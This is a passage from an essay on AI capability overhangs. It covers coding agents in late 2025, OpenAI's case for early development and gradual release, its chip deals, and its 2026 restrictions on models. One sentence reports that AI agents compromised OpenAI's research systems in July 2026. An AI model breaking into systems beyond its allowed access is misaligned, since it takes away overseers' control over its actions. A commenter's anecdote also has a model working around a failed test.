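New models can also reveal what old ones could have done. Companies that tried GPT-4 before its release told OpenAI that it made some applications easier to build, and that these might have been possible with GPT-3.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, nobody had explored them because GPT-3.5 was so sensitive to small changes in wording. People who credit all such applications to GPT-4 will underestimate how much ability went unused before it.

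### The coding overhang of December 2025

The same difficulty arose when programmers began to hand most of their work to AI. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called much of what coding agents produced "slop" and still preferred to write code himself, with AI completing his lines. In late December he wrote that he could be ten times as productive if he just learned to combine the tools that had appeared over the past year. A forum post, *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, took this to mean that the tools already had the ability and users had to catch up.

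Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, replied that he often felt the same. In 30 days he had made 259 sets of changes to Claude Code, adding 40,000 lines and removing 38,000, and AI had written every line. He found that new colleagues, even recent graduates, sometimes used the latest model best because they didn't remember what older models couldn't do. This is good evidence of unused ability, since the obstacle was experienced people's habits. But Cherny had a product to promote, and another Anthropic employee noted that many such changes are only a few lines long.

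Commenters were divided. One said that output improved noticeably if the user asked the model to review its own work. Another had asked Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's newest model, to restore a user's session after a lost connection. It proposed a design that didn't work. When the commenter supplied a better one, it left out the crucial step, and after a test failed it tried to patch the problem another way.

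Two months later, Karpathy gave the models most of the credit. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", because the new models were better and kept going on long tasks. *November Inflection* (2026) likewise credits Opus 4.5, used with Claude Code.

Most of the change came from new models, though better use of them also contributed. Claude Code had been available since February 2025, along with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If unused ability had explained most of the change, skilled users could have got the December results that spring, but one commenter remembered 3.7 Sonnet as barely usable.

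Nobody measured whether the remaining gain was tenfold, and programmers are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their effect.

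AI companies have an interest in this version of the claim, because it implies that customers can already get far more from what they pay for. In an interview published by The Singju Post, Altman described a "product overhang" and told startup founders that existing products were far behind the models. He may well be right, but he was also describing an opportunity to people who would buy OpenAI's models to pursue it.

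### Two arguments for moving early

OpenAI argued for gradual release long before it mentioned overhangs. In 2019 it published its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions. It later said in a comment to the US government that it did this to "give people time to assess the properties of these models". In 2022 it argued for releasing models on the grounds that real use had taught it about kinds of misuse it hadn't expected, such as promotions for dubious medical products.

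OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, repeated that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt. It added that many people at the company thought it safest for powerful AI to arrive early and take off slowly, and that an early arrival would probably bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

The argument for building models early is independent of the argument for releasing them gradually. A company could build early and keep its models secret, or build late and release them in small steps. Evidence that people learn from using weak models supports gradual release, but it doesn't show that the next model should be built sooner.

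Readers who discussed the essay in *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"* disagreed about what it meant by an overhang. One objected that the overhang is larger if AI arrives early, because developers would have spent far less than they could. Another replied that after a ten-year delay, the same AI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader meant unspent money, as Jones did, and the second meant cheap hardware, as AI Impacts did, so an early arrival increases the first kind of overhang and reduces the second.

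Hadshar and Lintz made a fuller case in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They thought that today's laboratories might be unusually cautious, and that it is easy to see who is building advanced AI while building it takes so much compute. They also argued that a year during takeoff is more useful to safety researchers than a year before it, so it makes sense to give up some time before takeoff to gain more during it.

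That trade works only if building sooner slows the takeoff. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives a reason for doubt, although its title suggests sympathy with OpenAI's position. In the model, takeoff begins at a fixed level of ability, and the largest remaining source of gains is better software. Developers who have invested more by then have bigger training clusters, so they can run more copies of the finished AI, which find the remaining software improvements faster. Spending more beforehand therefore makes the takeoff faster, unless investment would have reached its ceiling before takeoff anyway.

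### Rivals, money and a quiet launch

Gradual release was supposed to make each new model a small step for the public, but most people got their first experience of a capable language model all at once, with ChatGPT. Before then, GPT-3 had mainly been available to developers. Altman thought ChatGPT was a small step and said he was confused by the surprise, since people had been able to see GPT-3 for almost three years.

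The launch also drew money and competitors. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, which put the company on track for a valuation of $29 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI reasoned that an early arrival of powerful AI would make cooperation easier. In the discussion of OpenAI's essay, one commenter argued that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI closer but made it harder for laboratories to cooperate.

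OpenAI studied the risk of a race. Its *GPT-4 System Card* lists lower safety standards and faster timelines among the dangers, and says that they were one reason the company spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Forecasters hired by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would slow the race. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the further delay. The company noted that quiet announcements had recently proved to have limited effect when a new ability is easy for anyone to use. It had launched ChatGPT as a "research preview", so quietly that many employees didn't notice.

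Altman's defence was that the rest of the industry would have had similar systems within a few years, and that society should start adapting while the stakes were low. He was right that others were close. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Google had chatbots too, but told its employees that the systems were too imperfect and could harm its reputation. But both companies held back until they saw how many people wanted ChatGPT, then released chatbots within months. Without OpenAI, another company would probably have released one eventually, but it might have taken a year or more.

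ChatGPT's effect on the largest training runs is less obvious than critics suggest. Measured by release date, the size of the largest known run grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. ChatGPT therefore didn't push growth above its earlier pace, although growth might have slowed without the new investment. It had more effect on the number of companies entering the field and on chip sales, which rose steeply in 2023.

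OpenAI later restated its defence more generally in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which argues that if AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The document attributes the caution over GPT-2 to the older belief that powerful AI would arrive in a single leap. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disagreed. He said the staged release of GPT-2 was already an example of the gradual approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, gradual release is compatible with far more caution than OpenAI showed after 2022.

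### Buying the chips that make an overhang

OpenAI's argument for building early depends on compute being scarce when powerful AI arrives. In early 2024 the press reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars to make more AI chips. In *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that this contradicted OpenAI's essay, because more chips would mean a larger overhang. One reader of the essay suspected that the overhang argument had been an excuse for what Altman wanted to do anyway.

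Later events have strengthened Lovely's case. In a later comment on his article, he noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that the company had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, so the deals were worth up to about a hundred times as much. They cover many years, and Epoch AI expects construction delays to push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

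The best defence is that the chips are being used. If a company already spends everything it can on training, a rival can't surprise it by drawing on unspent money, so Jones's kind of overhang shrinks. Christiano expected a slow takeoff to involve heavy spending before AI reaches human level. A commenter on Lovely's article accused him of misunderstanding the term "fast takeoff".

This defence doesn't help with the overhang the essay seems to have meant. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold. If the last insight needed to build an AI researcher had arrived at the end of 2025 instead of two years earlier, the company could have run about 17 times as many copies, and under Shulman's equation their work would have gone about 17 times as fast. The chips were busy with other work, but OpenAI could have reassigned them. To keep the overhang small,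 a company would have to build AI quickly and buy chips slowly. Larger models need more chips, so in practice no leading laboratory could do both.

The essay suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. No such agreement was in force by December 2026.

### Holding models back in 2026

OpenAI had always said that it might become more careful, and in 2023 it promised to change its plans significantly if releasing models began to do more harm than good, for example by speeding up an unsafe race. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to an oil company that praises environmentalists and promises to do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat. Such a promise requires no action until somebody decides that its condition has been met.

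In 2026 OpenAI kept part of its promise by restricting itself, at least briefly, but only after something had gone wrong. On 20 July, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service used for training, and reinforcement learning on its newest models stopped for two weeks. In August it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the company's compute "moved rather than stopped" during the restrictions, so OpenAI kept using its chips for other work.

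OpenAI's approach to releasing models has also changed. In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), Altman predicted that stronger models would need more finely graded release. OpenAI later said that it might limit some models to trusted users, or publish an AI's output while keeping the AI private. The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 fit the second approach, since anyone could read the proofs but nobody outside the company could use the model that wrote them.

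Holding models back doesn't have to make the steps larger. If a laboratory releases every model six months after finishing it, the public sees the same steps, only later. A step grows when the laboratory skips a model or lengthens the delay, and either one now enlarges the step more than it used to. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it. When the length of the tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months, adding seven months to a delay doubled the next public step. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the same addition makes the step almost four times as large.

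Even a steady delay in releasing models leaves laboratories knowing more than everybody else. At the pace of late 2026, a model finished six months after the best public one could do tasks about three times as long. Its developer can use it for research before releasing it. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that agents had taken over much of their technical problem-solving. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

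The argument that the public will discover what a model can do is also weaker for a limited release. A few hundred trusted testers will find fewer of the model's abilities than a million users would, so more will surface after the wide release, when the model is harder to withdraw. But if one of those abilities is breaking into computers, it is much better for the trusted testers to find it first. A laboratory can get some of both benefits by releasing weaker models while it studies the strongest one, as OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT and held back GPT-4.
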